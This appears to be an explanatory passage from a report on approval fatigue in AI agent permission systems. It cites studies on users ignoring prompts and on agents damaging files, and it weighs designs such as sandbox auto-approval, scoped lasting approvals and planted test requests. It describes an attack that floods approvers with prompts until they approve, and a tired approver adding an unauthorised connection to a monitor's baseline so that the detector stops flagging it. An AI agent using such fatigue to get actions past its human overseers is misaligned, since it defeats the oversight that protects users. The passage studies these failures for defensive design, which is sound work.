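Two studies suggest that people stop reading permission prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants reported reading the prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had enabled automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. The first study is small and relies on self-reporting. The second covers only cases that went wrong, so it cannot show how often automatic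 approval leads to damage. Neither measures how much each additional prompt reduces an approver's attention.

An attacker can cause fatigue by triggering many prompts. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated this attack. It always succeeded when the number of prompts was unlimited, and with limits it succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials for most designs. The approvers were programs, and changing the assumptions about fatigue changed the ranking of approval policies. The results support limiting prompts but cannot establish the best limit.

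Fatigue also affects monitors that learn from approval decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of a real preference. If the company's baseline treated every approved connection as normal, a tired approver could add an unauthorised one to the baseline with a single click, and the detector would stop reporting it.

Operators can reduce the number of prompts by approving actions automatically inside a sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. This protects the user only if the sandbox is set up correctly, and a sandbox on the harness machine does not limit what a remote bank server does. Operators could also use systems that prompt users only about risky actions. In principle these combine few prompts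 with high security, but the same paper found none in production use. They would also be subject to the errors of whatever detector decides which actions are risky.

Another approach is to narrow what a lasting approval covers. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system in which "Always Allow" applies only within a boundary, such as one folder or one company's e-mail addresses. Participants gave lasting approvals 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts, but each approval covered much less. For the payer, a lasting approval might cover payments below a set amount to suppliers it has paid before. A new supplier or a larger sum would still produce a prompt.

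The content of the request may matter as much as the number of requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment to test this, in which 80 volunteers made 960 approval decisions using four screens. Two of the screens contained the same facts, but one listed them in time order and the other arranged them to show the combined consequences of the agent's actions. Comparing the decisions made with these two screens separates the effect of the arrangement from the effect of having more information.

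The company can test its own approvers in the same way by planting requests that they should refuse. If it mixes one planted request into every 20 real ones and records the answers, it can measure how often approvers catch a violation and whether that rate falls towards the end of the day. The test sizes above apply to people too, so an approver who refuses all ten planted requests may still miss a quarter of such requests in general.
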